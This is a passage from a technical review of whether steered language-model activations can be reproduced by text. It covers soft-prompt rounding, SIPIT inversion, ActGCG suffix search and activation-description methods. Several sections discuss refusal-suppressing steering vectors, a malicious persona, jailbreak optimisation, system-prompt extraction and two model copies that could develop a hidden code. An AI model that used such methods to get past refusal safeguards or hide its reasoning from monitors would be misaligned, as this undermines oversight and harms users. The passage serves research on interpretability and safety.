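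In a third test, the researchers rounded the vector to the nearest token at regular intervals during training and then resumed from that token. The loss jumped at every rounding and then fell again, but the jumps didn't get smaller. Using other distance measures, comparing the embeddings in fewer dimensions, and optimising ten vectors instead of one didn't fix this. The procedure resembles PEZ but lacks its main feature. Each rounding discarded the continuous copy, and between roundings the optimiser could rely on vectors that match no token, so the test doesn't show how well PEZ would have worked.

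In a preliminary test reported in an appendix, Mishra and colleagues placed between one and 15 soft tokens before a prompt and optimised them to reproduce the reply that the model had given under steering. The best soft prefix didn't reproduce the reply even before it was rounded to real tokens, so rounding didn't cause the failure. Even free input vectors may be unable to imitate this kind of steering, or the optimiser may have failed to find the right ones.

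Rounding can also return the text the researcher started with. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) changed the behaviour of four models with perturbations so small that every prompt rounded back to its original wording.

### Why the closest token can act so differently

Khashabi and colleagues tested how loosely a soft prompt's effect is tied to the text it rounds to. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large to do two things at once, by minimising

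task loss + γ × distance to the embeddings of a chosen text

The tasks were five kinds of text classification, such as judging film reviews and sorting news by topic. The chosen texts were unrelated to these tasks. They consisted of 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random passages from a large collection of training text. The weight γ set the balance between the two aims. For comparison, the researchers trained soft prompts of the same length without the distance term.

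The soft prompts met both aims. Averaged over the texts, accuracy on the film reviews fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, and the rounded prompt overlapped with the chosen text by 98%. The worst case was a task about what type of answer a question needs, where accuracy fell from 88.0% to 86.0% and the overlap was 86%. One soft prompt sorted news by topic with 89% accuracy, yet it rounded word for word to an instruction to combine two facts into a conclusion. Another, which rated film reviews, rounded to a line of computer code.

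Khashabi and colleagues also chose texts that correctly described each task. The soft prompts still lost about 1.5% of their accuracy on average, similar to the loss with irrelevant texts. If the words nearest to a soft prompt contributed to its effect, a correct description should have helped.

The researchers looked for these mismatches deliberately and started each search at the embeddings of the chosen text. Their results show that such soft prompts exist and are easy to find, but not how often an ordinary soft prompt rounds to something misleading. With only four tokens, the overlap fell below 60%, probably because the optimiser has little freedom in so short a prompt. Accuracy fell less in larger models, by 0.2% in the largest version of GPT-2 and 1.2% in the smallest.

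Part of the explanation is geometric. Nearest-token projection divides the embedding space into one cell per token, and every vector in a cell rounds to that token. Each cell contains infinitely many vectors, and a soft prompt can use any of them. Khashabi and colleagues argue that, in a deep network, the vectors in a cell are unlikely to all have similar effects. A soft prompt enters before the first layer, so each layer can amplify a small difference at the input into a large difference in the output. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because its only input vectors are those of real tokens.

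The nearest token may also not be a meaningful match when an optimised vector is far from the whole vocabulary. For example, if the vector has length 10 and every token's embedding has length 1, then by the triangle inequality every token is between 9 and 11 away from the vector. The nearest token is therefore at most 18% closer than the farthest, and which token is nearest may depend on details unrelated to the vector's effect.

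Distances between real tokens are also an unreliable guide. Language models tend to give similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts, so "German" and "French" may be close neighbours even though asking for an answer in German is different from asking for one in French. When a soft prompt has several vectors, rounding picks a token for each one separately, although the effect depends on the combination of tokens.

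### Which texts a failed rounding rules out

When rounding fails, it rules out only the sequence of tokens that is closest under the chosen measure of distance. Other sequences may still work. In at least two cases, researchers have rounded or tried to decode soft prompts for behaviour that text could demonstrably produce.

Akar tested rounding with a steering vector that makes models answer in German. He placed 20 soft tokens after each of 30 English questions and optimised them until the activations at the chat software's marker tokens came close to their steered values. At the lower of two steering strengths, the soft tokens made Gemma-2-2B answer in German in 97% of cases and Qwen3-1.7B in 93%. When Akar rounded the soft tokens to the nearest real tokens by cosine similarity, the resulting text produced no German answers, though he doesn't say which model or steering strength he used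 for this test. Yet a direct search over real tokens, at the lower strength, found text that made Gemma answer in German in 53% of cases and Qwen in 80%.

Akar treats the soft suffixes as an upper bound on how well any suffix can match the steered activations. This is reasonable because soft tokens include real tokens as a special case, although an optimiser may not find the best soft tokens. The bound doesn't apply to behaviour, however. At double the steering strength, the rate at which the soft suffixes made Qwen reply in German fell to 70%, because the model often returned an empty reply. Wen and colleagues also found that real tokens outperformed soft ones when they optimised prompts against a model that matches images with text and then passed the prompts to an image generator. On one collection of images, the pictures generated from eight real tokens had an average similarity of 0.70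 to the originals, compared with 0.41 for eight soft tokens.

The other case comes from research on protecting system prompts, the instructions that a company places before a user's message. Users can often trick a model into revealing these instructions, so Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, replaced them with soft prompts. For an instruction such as "Talk like a pirate!", they started from random values and optimised a soft prompt until the model's replies to sample questions matched its replies under the original instruction. On eight measures of similarity, the soft prompt's replies were about as close to the original ones as those produced by the written instruction itself.

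In this case, a text counterpart under the same-behaviour standard certainly exists, because the original instruction is one. But when Pape and colleagues tried to recover it, even their most successful method, which had full access to the model and the soft prompt, produced only individual words and no meaningful text. The soft prompt had kept the instruction's function without staying near its wording. A failure first found inside a model, however, may not have a text counterpart at all.

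The number of untested alternatives grows with the length of the soft prompt. Rounding 20 vectors tests only one of the roughly 10¹⁰² sequences counted earlier. For the single vector that kept the reasoning model running, there are only about 128,000 one-token texts to compare. A researcher could try them all on a few questions to learn whether any single token has the same effect, though longer texts would remain untested.

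## Experiments that recover text from activations

It is feasible to try every token in the vocabulary at a single position. A researcher with a text's activations can repeat this search one position at a time, because the activation at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. Nikolaou and colleagues used this to turn their injectivity theorem into SIPIT, a procedure that recovers a text from its activations at one layer. Mishra and colleagues then ran SIPIT on steered activations to see whether it would return any text.

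### Recovering a three-token sentence

Suppose a toy model has the four-token vocabulary of the previous section. Its activation at each position is the token's embedding plus half the previous token's embedding. Someone types "German today thanks", and a researcher who cannot see the text has the three activations (2, 6), (2, 4) and (6.5, 3.5). The table shows the activation each token would produce at each step.

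| Token tried | Position 1 | Position 2, after "German" | Position 3, after "German today" |
|---|---|---|---|
| please | (3, 2) | (4, 5) | (3.5, 2.5) |
| today | (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| thanks | (6, 3) | (7, 6) | (6.5, 3.5) |
| German | (2, 6) | (3, 9) | (2.5, 6.5) |

At position 1, only "German" gives (2, 6), so the researcher fixes it as the first token. After "German", only "today" gives (2, 4), and after "German today", only "thanks" gives (6.5, 3.5). The search takes at most 12 trials, although there are 64 possible three-token texts.

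SIPIT needs at most T × V trials for a text of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a 20-token text takes at most 2.56 million trials, although there are about 10¹⁰² possible texts of that length. The injectivity theorem implies that two different tokens after the same beginning almost never give the same activation, so exactly one token matches at each step and SIPIT returns the right text with probability one.

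Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that SIPIT tolerates some noise. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the activations of any two candidate tokens at a position. If the recorded activation is off by less than Δ/2, it is still closer to the true token's activation than to any other candidate's. In the toy model, the closest pair at position 1 is "please" and "today", which are 2.24 apart, so SIPIT still identifies the right token there if the error is less than 1.12.

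SIPIT therefore depends on how well a model separates texts that differ only in their last token. The six-model collision tests described earlier mostly compared unrelated texts. In a more targeted test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose last-token states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states. They found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or in Gemma 3 1B, for which they compared more than 343 billion pairs.

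To save time, SIPIT uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. In GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long and some of them random strings, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order was just as accurate but took about 65 minutes. PEZ, which adjusts all the tokens of a prompt together, took even longer and recovered none of the prompts. SIPIT also recovered all of the 10-token prompts tested in 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary on average.

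The procedure requires the activations at every position of a layer. The last token's activation almost surely identifies the whole text, but with that activation alone, one can't check the first token before guessing the second, so the number of texts to consider is again 10¹⁰². Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

### Gradient search and trained inverters

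Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2 Small. They also worked from left to right, but at each position they optimised an input vector that need not correspond to a real token, until the model's last-layer activation came close to the recorded one. They then listed the tokens nearest to that vector, ran the model on each in turn, and kept the first whose activation matched. If none matched, they kept the nearest token.

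The method recovers more prompts when the search uses more computing. With a short search and 100 candidate tokens per position, it recovered 35% of 10-token prompts from web pages exactly, and 10% of those from Wikipedia. With the standard settings of 1,000 optimisation steps and 2,000 candidates, it recovered 66.9% of the web prompts. The most thorough search, with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, recovered 97.5%.

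Much of the last improvement seems to come from the longer optimisation, although Słowikowski and Majewski attribute it to the larger number of candidates. The number of steps doubled as well, and in a separate test that kept the candidates at 2,000, doubling the steps raised the rate to about 84%. The larger candidate list was also very long, at 10,000 tokens, or about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary.

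An exact match requires ten correct tokens in a row, so an error rate of about 4% per token lowers the recovery rate to 67%. One error also spoils the rest of the text, because the method conditions each later position on the wrong beginning. Most errors involved very common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. These tokens have many close neighbours in GPT-2's embedding space, so a small error in the optimised vector makes the method select the wrong token. The method recovered names, technical terms and digits much more reliably.

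Słowikowski and Majewski can detect a failed recovery without knowing the original text. They run the model on the recovered tokens and add up the differences between the resulting activations and the recorded ones. By the end of a 10-token prompt, this total was about ten billion times larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones.

SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts at 0.65 seconds per token, while the most thorough gradient search recovered 96% of the same prompts at 30.6 seconds per token. SIPIT tests a real token after every optimisation step, whereas the gradient search does so only at the end.

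Other researchers have trained separate models to do the inversion. Nikolaou and colleagues describe two by John Morris and colleagues. One reconstructs text from a language model's next-token probabilities, and the other from a text encoder's output. These inverters don't need activations at every position, but their reconstructions are usually approximate. They also return text for any vector, even one that no text could have produced. SIPIT is better suited to testing steered states because it can return no match.

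### What SIPIT returned for steered states

Mishra and colleagues used chat versions of three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, because SIPIT has to try the entire vocabulary when no token matches. They chose ten harmful requests that the models answered when steering suppressed refusal, and ten questions, such as how to get ahead in a career quickly, that the models answered with a malicious persona when steered.

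SIPIT recovered the prompts from the unsteered activations in all three models. It recovered nothing from the steered activations, where no token matched even at the first position for any prompt in any model.

The researchers then took the closest token at each position anyway. The resulting text usually matched the original prompt word for word, and otherwise differed only slightly, for example in the marker that ends the user's turn. The unsteered model always behaved normally when given this text. On the career question, the steered Llama had recommended sabotaging other people, while the unsteered model responded to the recovered prompt with advice about setting goals and building a network. Steering Llama more strongly moved the activations further away, but the closest text remained similar to the original prompt.

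Mishra and colleagues conclude that steering shifts activations in ways that no other prompt can imitate. But there is a simpler explanation for why the original prompt came back. At the layer where the researchers steer, the steered activation at each prompt token is the ordinary activation r plus αv. Another token, with activation rᵤ, is closer to it than the original token only if

αv · (rᵤ − r) > ½‖rᵤ − r‖²

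This requires the steering vector to point strongly from the original token's activation towards the other token's. There is little reason to expect a vector that represents refusal or a persona to point from one particular word towards another. The original token can therefore remain the closest even when the steered activation is far from every token.

The toy model behaves the same way. Adding (1, −1) to each activation of "German today thanks" gives (3, 5), (3, 3) and (7.5, 2.5). No activation in the table matches these exactly, but the closest tokens are still "German", "today" and "thanks", each 1.4 away. These tokens would be the closest whether or not some other text made the model behave as it does under steering.

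SIPIT's failure at the first position also doesn't show whether text can produce a behaviour, because the non-surjectivity theorem predicts that failure for almost every steering vector. SIPIT would almost certainly fail in the same way on a vector that makes a model answer in German, even though the words "Answer in German" produce the same behaviour.

SIPIT also searches only texts of the same length as the original, compared position by position. It never tries adding words at the start, which would change the activations at all the original positions. In the toy model, steering by (1, 3) moves the first activation from (2, 6) to (3, 9), the same activation that "German" produces after another "German". SIPIT misses this match because it tries only single tokens at position 1. The match fails at the next token, where the steered activation is (3, 7) but the longer text gives (2, 4).

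Fixing tokens from left to right is safe when searching for an exact match, since any matching text of the same length must begin with the one token that matches at position 1. When searching for a near match, however, it can miss the closest text. If one token is 1.0 away from the target at position 1 and another is 1.1 away, SIPIT keeps the first, even if the second would allow much closer matches at every later position. The text that Mishra and colleagues built from the closest tokens may therefore not be the closest text of that length.

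They required a nearly exact match. Running many candidates through a model at once introduces small numerical differences, so they accepted a token when its activation was about ten times closer to the target than the next best candidate's. They didn't test whether a looser match would have been close enough to change the model's behaviour.

### Methods that describe an activation in words

Several other methods turn activations into text without trying to recover the input. Given an activation from "What is the capital of France?", inversion should return that sentence, while a descriptive method might return "a geography question in English, probably answered with the name of a city". The description may be accurate and useful, but giving it to the model as input wouldn't produce the same activation.

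*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main approaches. The simplest, used in Patchscopes by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, inserts an activation into a prompt template and has a model continue the text. In LatentQA, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt instead train a model to answer questions about activations. They take the activations from conversations in which they already know the answer, for instance because an earlier instruction set the topic. Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles and found that they answer better if they are first trained on a more general task.

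In one such practice task, which is close to inversion, the oracle receives an activation and has to reproduce up to 50 of the tokens that led to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles on two or three million examples of this task before training them to answer questions. On one test, these oracles generated an attempt at the preceding text instead of answering the question. All of their oracles were also sensitive to wording. Simple rephrasings of a question changed test scores by up to ten percentage points, and a cue in the question could lead an oracle to give a confident but made-up answer.

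Their own method, which they developed at the AI company Anthropic, doesn't need questions with known answers. It trains two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a token's embedding and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads the description and produces an activation ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

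‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers cannot directly check a description, because nobody knows exactly what an activation encodes. Anthropic explains in a summary of the work that the second copy provides an indirect check by reconstructing the activation from the description.

Without further precautions, the two copies could develop a private code. Some early training runs did produce garbled text from which the reconstructor could still recover the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text. To check the final version for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. A description in a private code would be of little use as an input, since it would mean little to the original model.

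The reconstructions are far from exact. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared distance of activations from their average)

which reached 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.75 means that the squared error is a quarter of what someone would get by always guessing the average activation, so the reconstruction is typically half as far from the target as the average is. By the standard of near matches, this is a loose one.

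The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's output included a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Broad claims about the subject were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. For ordinary activations, a researcher can catch such errors by checking the source text. A steered state may have no source text, and the verbaliser was trained on activations from real text.

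Some evidence suggests that descriptions remain informative under steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude Opus 4.6 towards or away from the idea that it was being tested. On six evaluations, steering towards the idea made transcripts more likely to have descriptions that mentioned testing, and steering away made them less likely to. This happened even on evaluations where the model never mentioned testing in its replies. A description may therefore identify what a steering vector has changed, even if its details are wrong.

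Other tools return single words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which applies one linear map to a layer's activations to read out the concepts they represent. A list of concepts is even less usable as a prompt than a paragraph of description.

These tools serve a different purpose from inversion. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. He cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, as a reason to inspect activations directly. A description used for inspection only has to help a person understand what the model is doing. It doesn't have to make the model do the same thing when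 given as input.

### Feeding the text back into the model

A description becomes a candidate text counterpart once someone tests it on the original model without steering. This round-trip test starts from a steered state r̃ at a stated layer, strength and set of positions. The researcher obtains a text z from r̃ by inversion or description, puts z in the prompt, and records the new activations and the model's behaviour.

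For the activations, a useful measure is

‖r(z) − r̃‖ / ‖r − r̃‖

where r is the activation for the original prompt and r(z) the activation with the new text, both without steering. A value of 0 is an exact match, and a value of 1 means that the new text is no closer to the target than the original prompt was. If the texts differ in length, the researcher can compare activations at the fixed marker tokens before the reply, as Akar did. For behaviour, the researcher can compare how often the model shows the steered behaviour with the new text, with steering and with neither.

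Experiments need to measure both activations and behaviour. In the toy model from the first section, the question with a stray "bitte" would pass only the activation test, and the one with "Answer in German" would pass only the behaviour test.

The test also needs comparison texts. If a verbaliser describes a steered state as "the reply should be in German", and giving the model that description makes it reply in German, then the description is a text counterpart under the same-behaviour standard. But anyone who knew what the steering vector was for could have written the same instruction. To find out whether reading the activation helped, the researcher would have to compare the description with such an instruction and with a description of an unrelated activation.

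Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert activations into text descriptions, then use the reconstructor to convert the descriptions back into activations. The reconstructor has its own trained weights and is used only for this second step. Its success shows that a description contains much of the information in an activation, but not that the original model would enter a similar state if it read the description.

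In one experiment, the researchers measured the original model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line indicated that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the resulting vectors. At sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering succeeded only about half the time. Replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer that earlier research had linked to planning. The researchers always gave the model the edited description as a vector, so the experiment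 doesn't show what effect the same words would have had in a prompt.

In another case, the researchers tested a description by changing the input text. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English message, and the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. This supports the description, but the researchers already had a text that produced the behaviour and were looking for the cause.

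Mishra and colleagues come closest to testing the full path from activations to text and back. They fed several kinds of text to unsteered models and checked whether it reproduced the steered models' activations and behaviour. The text formed from SIPIT's closest tokens reproduced neither. Prompts with many worked examples often reproduced the behaviour but not the activations. The researchers also used GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt to improve its results, to look for prompts that would reproduce the steered replies. It typically produced prompts that quoted part of the steered reply and asked the model to repeat it, but these reproduced neither the behaviour nor the activations.

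Finally, they put an entire steered reply in the prompt and told the model to copy it. Llama-3.2-1B copied it word for word, yet its activations at those words still differed from the steered ones, so identical output doesn't show that a text has recreated the internal state. The copying prompt also isn't a real text counterpart of the steered behaviour, because it already contains everything the model writes. A round-trip test that counts matching replies has to exclude such prompts, for example by checking whether the same text also changes the model's answers to questions that the text doesn't quote.

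## Experiments that search for text matching a steered state

A steered state almost never has an exact match in text, but researchers can search for text that comes close. In a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar searched over real tokens and found short texts that made each of four models answer at least 26 of 30 questions in German. Mishra and colleagues found that prompts that moved a model's behaviour towards the steered behaviour moved its activations away from the steered activations. Both results can hold because the two studies compared activations at different positions and looked for different kinds of match.

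### Swapping tokens to approach a target

Akar's method, ActGCG, starts by building a target. He gives a model an English question, such as "What is the capital of France?", and adds the "answer in German" vector at the marker tokens between the user's message and the reply. He does this at four layers, each with its own vector. The resulting activation at layer ℓ and marker position p is the target t(ℓ, p). He then removes the steering, appends a suffix of 20 tokens to the question, and measures how far the new activations a(ℓ, p) are from the target:

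loss = Σ ‖a(ℓ, p) − t(ℓ, p)‖², summed over the four layers and all marker tokens

A loss of zero would mean an exact match at those layers and positions. The marker tokens suit this purpose partly because the model predicts the first word of its reply from the last one.

The search procedure comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make a model begin its reply with chosen words. Akar kept the procedure and replaced the objective. In each round, the method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each suffix token's embedding, and uses it to estimate what a swap would do:

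estimated change in loss = gradient · (new token's embedding − old token's embedding)

It then samples from the most promising swaps, runs the model on each resulting suffix, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Akar ran 250 rounds, starting from a row of x's.

The four-token vocabulary from the earlier sections can illustrate one round. Suppose the suffix has two tokens, and the activation at a single marker token is the average of their embeddings. The target is (2, 5). The search starts from "please please", which gives an activation of (3, 2) and a loss of 1² + 3² = 10. The gradient for either token's embedding is (1, −3).

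| Swap one "please" for | Estimated change | New activation | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| today | +1 | (2, 1.5) | 12.25 |
| thanks | 0 | (4.5, 2.5) | 12.5 |
| German | −13 | (2.5, 4) | 1.25 |

GCG picks "German", the token farthest from "please" in this vocabulary. Plain rounding after a small step would have returned "please". The loss falls by 8.75, less than the estimated 13. Because these estimates can be wrong, GCG tests swaps before choosing one. In the next round, a second "German" lowers the loss to 1. No pair of tokens gives a lower loss, so the search ends with a near match.

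### German replies from four models

Doubling the strength of the steering vector in the target raised the rate of German replies from 53% to 87% for Gemma-2-2B and from 80% to 97% for Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-4B also reached 97%, and Llama-3.2-3B reached 100%. Each rate is based on 30 questions, each with its own suffix. A reply counted as German if language-detection software classified it as German and it wasn't just a repeated phrase.

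Akar tested the steering itself only on Gemma. Steering at the marker tokens produced German replies to 90% of the questions, one question more than the suffixes did. A difference this small means little, because repeated runs with different random seeds gave noticeably different results. Running Gemma at higher numerical precision also raised the rate for the weaker vector from 53% to 70%, which Akar considers within the normal variation between runs.

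Akar's method of matching activations worked better than two alternatives. He used GCG in its original form to make the model begin with a fixed German sentence, and this succeeded on 37% of questions with Gemma and 83% with Qwen3-1.7B. He tried only one sentence, and another might have done better. An earlier activation-based method, which matches the direction of the steering vector but ignores distance, reached 40% on Gemma, or 53% when Akar applied it at the same marker tokens as his own method.

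A steering vector works on many questions, so a suffix for a single question is a weak counterpart. Akar therefore also searched for one suffix that lowered the total loss over 20 questions, and tested it on 30 new ones. In some runs, he paused the search halfway to have a larger model, GPT-5.5, rewrite the suffix as fluent text.

| Suffix | Training questions | New questions | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
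| Gemma-2-2B | 90% | 73% | Gemma-1.1-2B 65%, Gemma-2-9B 5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95% | 80% | Qwen2.5-1.5B 95%, Qwen3-4B 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | 97% | Llama-3.2-1B 95% |
| Gemma-2-2B, rewritten midway | 95% | 97% | Gemma-1.1-2B 83%, Gemma-2-9B 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, rewritten midway | 100% | 100% | – |

The most striking change was on Gemma-2-9B, where the success rate rose from 5% to 100%, even though Akar tested the rewritten suffix on new questions and the original one on its training questions. Rewriting made no significant difference to the final loss on the model used for the search, so something other than closeness to the target must explain the improvement. Most likely, the rewritten suffix refers to German in words that other models can also interpret, so it works as an ordinary instruction. Rewriting the suffix only at the end was less reliable. The success rate on Gemma was then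 70% with GPT-5.5 as the rewriter and 0% with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

Akar used "Please answer in German", the obvious text counterpart of an "answer in German" vector, only as a starting point for the search. The resulting suffixes succeeded on between 87% and 100% of questions, no better than those that started from a row of x's. He doesn't report how well the original instruction worked on its own. If it already worked on every question, the search made it less effective on three of the four models.

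The unchanged instruction's distance from the target would be just as informative. If the instruction made the models answer in German while their activations stayed far from the steered ones, a near match wouldn't be necessary for the behaviour. If its activations were close to the target, the vector and the instruction would seem to have similar effects inside the model. Akar plots the loss mainly as a fraction of its starting value. The plots show that most of the improvement came in the first 100 rounds, but not how the remaining distance compares with how far steering moved the activations.

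### Turning a suffix back into a vector

Akar also ran the comparison in reverse. For each of Gemma's 30 questions, he measured the difference in activations at the marker tokens with and without the suffix. He then removed the suffix and added that difference as a steering vector. With each question's own vector, Gemma answered in German on 50% of questions at normal strength and 63% at double strength. With a single vector averaged over all 30 questions, the rates were 67% and 80%. The suffixes therefore share a component that pushes the model towards German, and averaging probably removes some of what is specific to each suffix.

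The reverse test also suggests that matching activations isn't the only way the suffixes work. Adding each question's own vector at normal strength roughly reproduces the shift that the suffix caused at the marker tokens, but it produced German replies only 50% of the time, compared with 87% for the suffixes. The comparison is inexact because Akar adds vectors at four layers, and the earlier additions carry forward into the later ones. Still, a plausible reason for a gap is that the model can attend directly to the words of a suffix while writing its reply, and a steered model has no suffix to attend to.

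Akar applied the same method to a vector that suppresses refusal, with only partial success. Refusal phrases disappeared from most replies, but a classifier that judged the content found harmful answers only about half as often as the phrase test suggested. Steering itself often failed to produce harmful answers, which limited what an imitation could achieve. The activation loss fell about as much as it had for German, but the intended behaviour appeared much less often. Akar suggests that the vector may have more to do with avoiding certain phrases than with complying with requests.

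### Prompts that change behaviour but not activations

Mishra and colleagues started from prompts already known to change behaviour and tested whether these prompts also reproduced the steered activations. In their many-example test, they placed up to 64 example exchanges before a question that the model would normally refuse. Each exchange paired another such question with the model's steered reply. To compare activations position by position, they ran the unsteered model on the examples, the test question and the steered reply to that question. They then measured the distance to the steered activations at the steered layer, separately for the question and the reply.

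In Llama-3.2-1B, 32 to 64 examples were enough to overcome many refusals, but the activations moved away from the steered ones. In small Qwen and Gemma models and a 4-bit version of Llama, success rates followed different patterns, and the distance from the steered activations rose only slightly but never came near zero. Mishra and colleagues conclude that examples and steering reach a similar result by different internal means.

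The evidence for a similar result is rather weak. The researchers counted a reply as successful if it contained no common refusal phrase, a kind of test that inflated results in Akar's experiments. In their published samples, the replies to prompts with the most examples no longer refuse but drift from the user's request, so the behaviour became more like the steered behaviour without matching it.

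The growing distance is also harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose steering moves an activation by 4 units in one direction. If a set of examples moves it by the same 4 units in that direction, but also by 5 units at right angles, it ends up 5 units from the steered activation. It started only 4 units away. In general, a prompt that shifts an activation by d leaves it further from the steered activation than before whenever

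‖d‖² > 2 d · (αv)

where αv is the shift that steering causes. Sixty-four examples change much more than a model's willingness to answer. They also change the topic, the format and the length of the conversation, and each of these can move the activations sideways. Measuring how far the examples moved the activations along v would show whether they also reproduced the steering shift. Mishra and colleagues report only the total distance, so their result is compatible with either answer.

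Their prompt-optimisation and copying tests, described in the previous section, are less informative. In experiments the researchers call preliminary, GEPA's prompts failed to overcome refusal training. In the published sample, the model refused even though the prompt told it to comply. These results are weak evidence about behaviours that a model will adopt on request. For a vector that makes a model answer in German, GEPA would probably suggest asking for German.

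The non-surjectivity theorem already predicts that the activations in the copying test will differ for almost any prompt, even when the words are identical. To learn more, the researchers would have to show that the difference was large compared with ordinary differences between prompts.

### Whether prompting and steering are equivalent

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) argue that prompting and steering both change how strongly a model "believes" that a concept applies. In their account, worked examples in the prompt provide evidence for the concept, while steering changes the prior, the strength of the belief before any evidence.

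The account measures belief in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the concept applies divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the log-odds are a linear function of the activation h, say w · h + c, then steering changes them to

w · (h + αv) + c = (w · h + c) + α(w · v)

The last term doesn't depend on the input, so steering adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains. Examples add to the log-odds too, but each one adds less than the one before. Together,

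log-odds = b + aα + γNᵏ

where N is the number of examples, α is the steering strength, and b is the starting point without either. The constants a and γ set how much steering and examples count, and k is less than 1.

As a harmless example, suppose the concept is "answers in German", with b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and k = ½. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples before it is as likely to answer in German as not, because √36 = 6, which offsets b. With steering at strength 1 it needs 16 examples, at strength 2 it needs 4, and at strength 3 it needs none. On this account, any amount of steering within the range where the formula holds corresponds to some number of examples.

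Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with yes-or-no questions about five personas, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They gave the model up to 128 example answers in the persona's style, varied the steering strength, and fitted the formula's four constants to the results. For strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions of how often the model would answer as the persona correlated with the observed rates at 0.98 on average. The formula also predicted how many examples it took for the persona's answers to become more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

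Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that the formula holds only for moderate steering strengths, describes average behaviour rather than individual answers, and covers only concepts with two alternatives. They also note that steering had no clear effect in some models, such as the small model Phi-4-mini.

Because each added example has less effect than the last, rare behaviours are also harder to reach than the theorem by Wolf and colleagues implies. The theorem assumes that each sentence adds the same amount of evidence on average, so a behaviour a thousand times rarer may need only one or two more sentences. In the German example, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer lowers b by about 6.9 and raises the number of examples needed from 36 to about 167.

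Mishra and colleagues call the belief account a useful abstraction but reject the idea that steering and prompting are equivalent. They argue that because steering reaches states that no prompt produces, there may be no set of examples that reproduces what happens inside a steered model. This is right about internal states, but it doesn't contradict the results of Bigelow and colleagues, who measured the probability of a one-word answer. Many different activations can give the same probability, just as two very different states in the toy model of the first section both led to German answers. Bigelow and colleagues also describe examples as turning the activations towards the concept's direction, but they didn't test this assumption.

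*Steer Like the LLM* compares steering with prompting more directly. The researchers ran the same reply through a model with and without an instruction in the prompt, and treated the difference in activations at each token as the instruction's internal effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to flatter the user had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. Steering at a single layer moved that layer's activations further from the prompted ones than they were without steering, but brought activations in later layers closer. Mishra and colleagues made their comparison at the steering layer, so they may have measured the mismatch where it was greatest.

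In the same experiment, the researchers also compared several instructions that asked for flattery in different words, and found that their effects differed. From the tenth layer onwards, a steering method trained to imitate such instructions came closer to the prompted activations than a differently worded instruction did. Prompts that lead to the same behaviour can produce quite different activations, so a distance between text and a steered state is evidence of a different mechanism only if it is larger than the usual distance between two such prompts. Neither Akar nor Mishra and colleagues report that comparison.

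How closely steering can imitate a prompt also depends on the behaviour. For several instructions about the format of a reply, training barely improved the imitation. The researchers conclude that changes along one direction per layer can't reproduce what those instructions do inside the model. Evidence that a steering vector and a prompt are interchangeable for one behaviour may therefore not apply to another.

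### Recovering a prompt from what a steered model writes

A text search can also use the steered model's outputs instead of its activations. Hu and colleagues did this for subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that never mentions it. For example, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers can come to prefer cats too. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt under which the original model would be most likely to produce the teacher's numbers.

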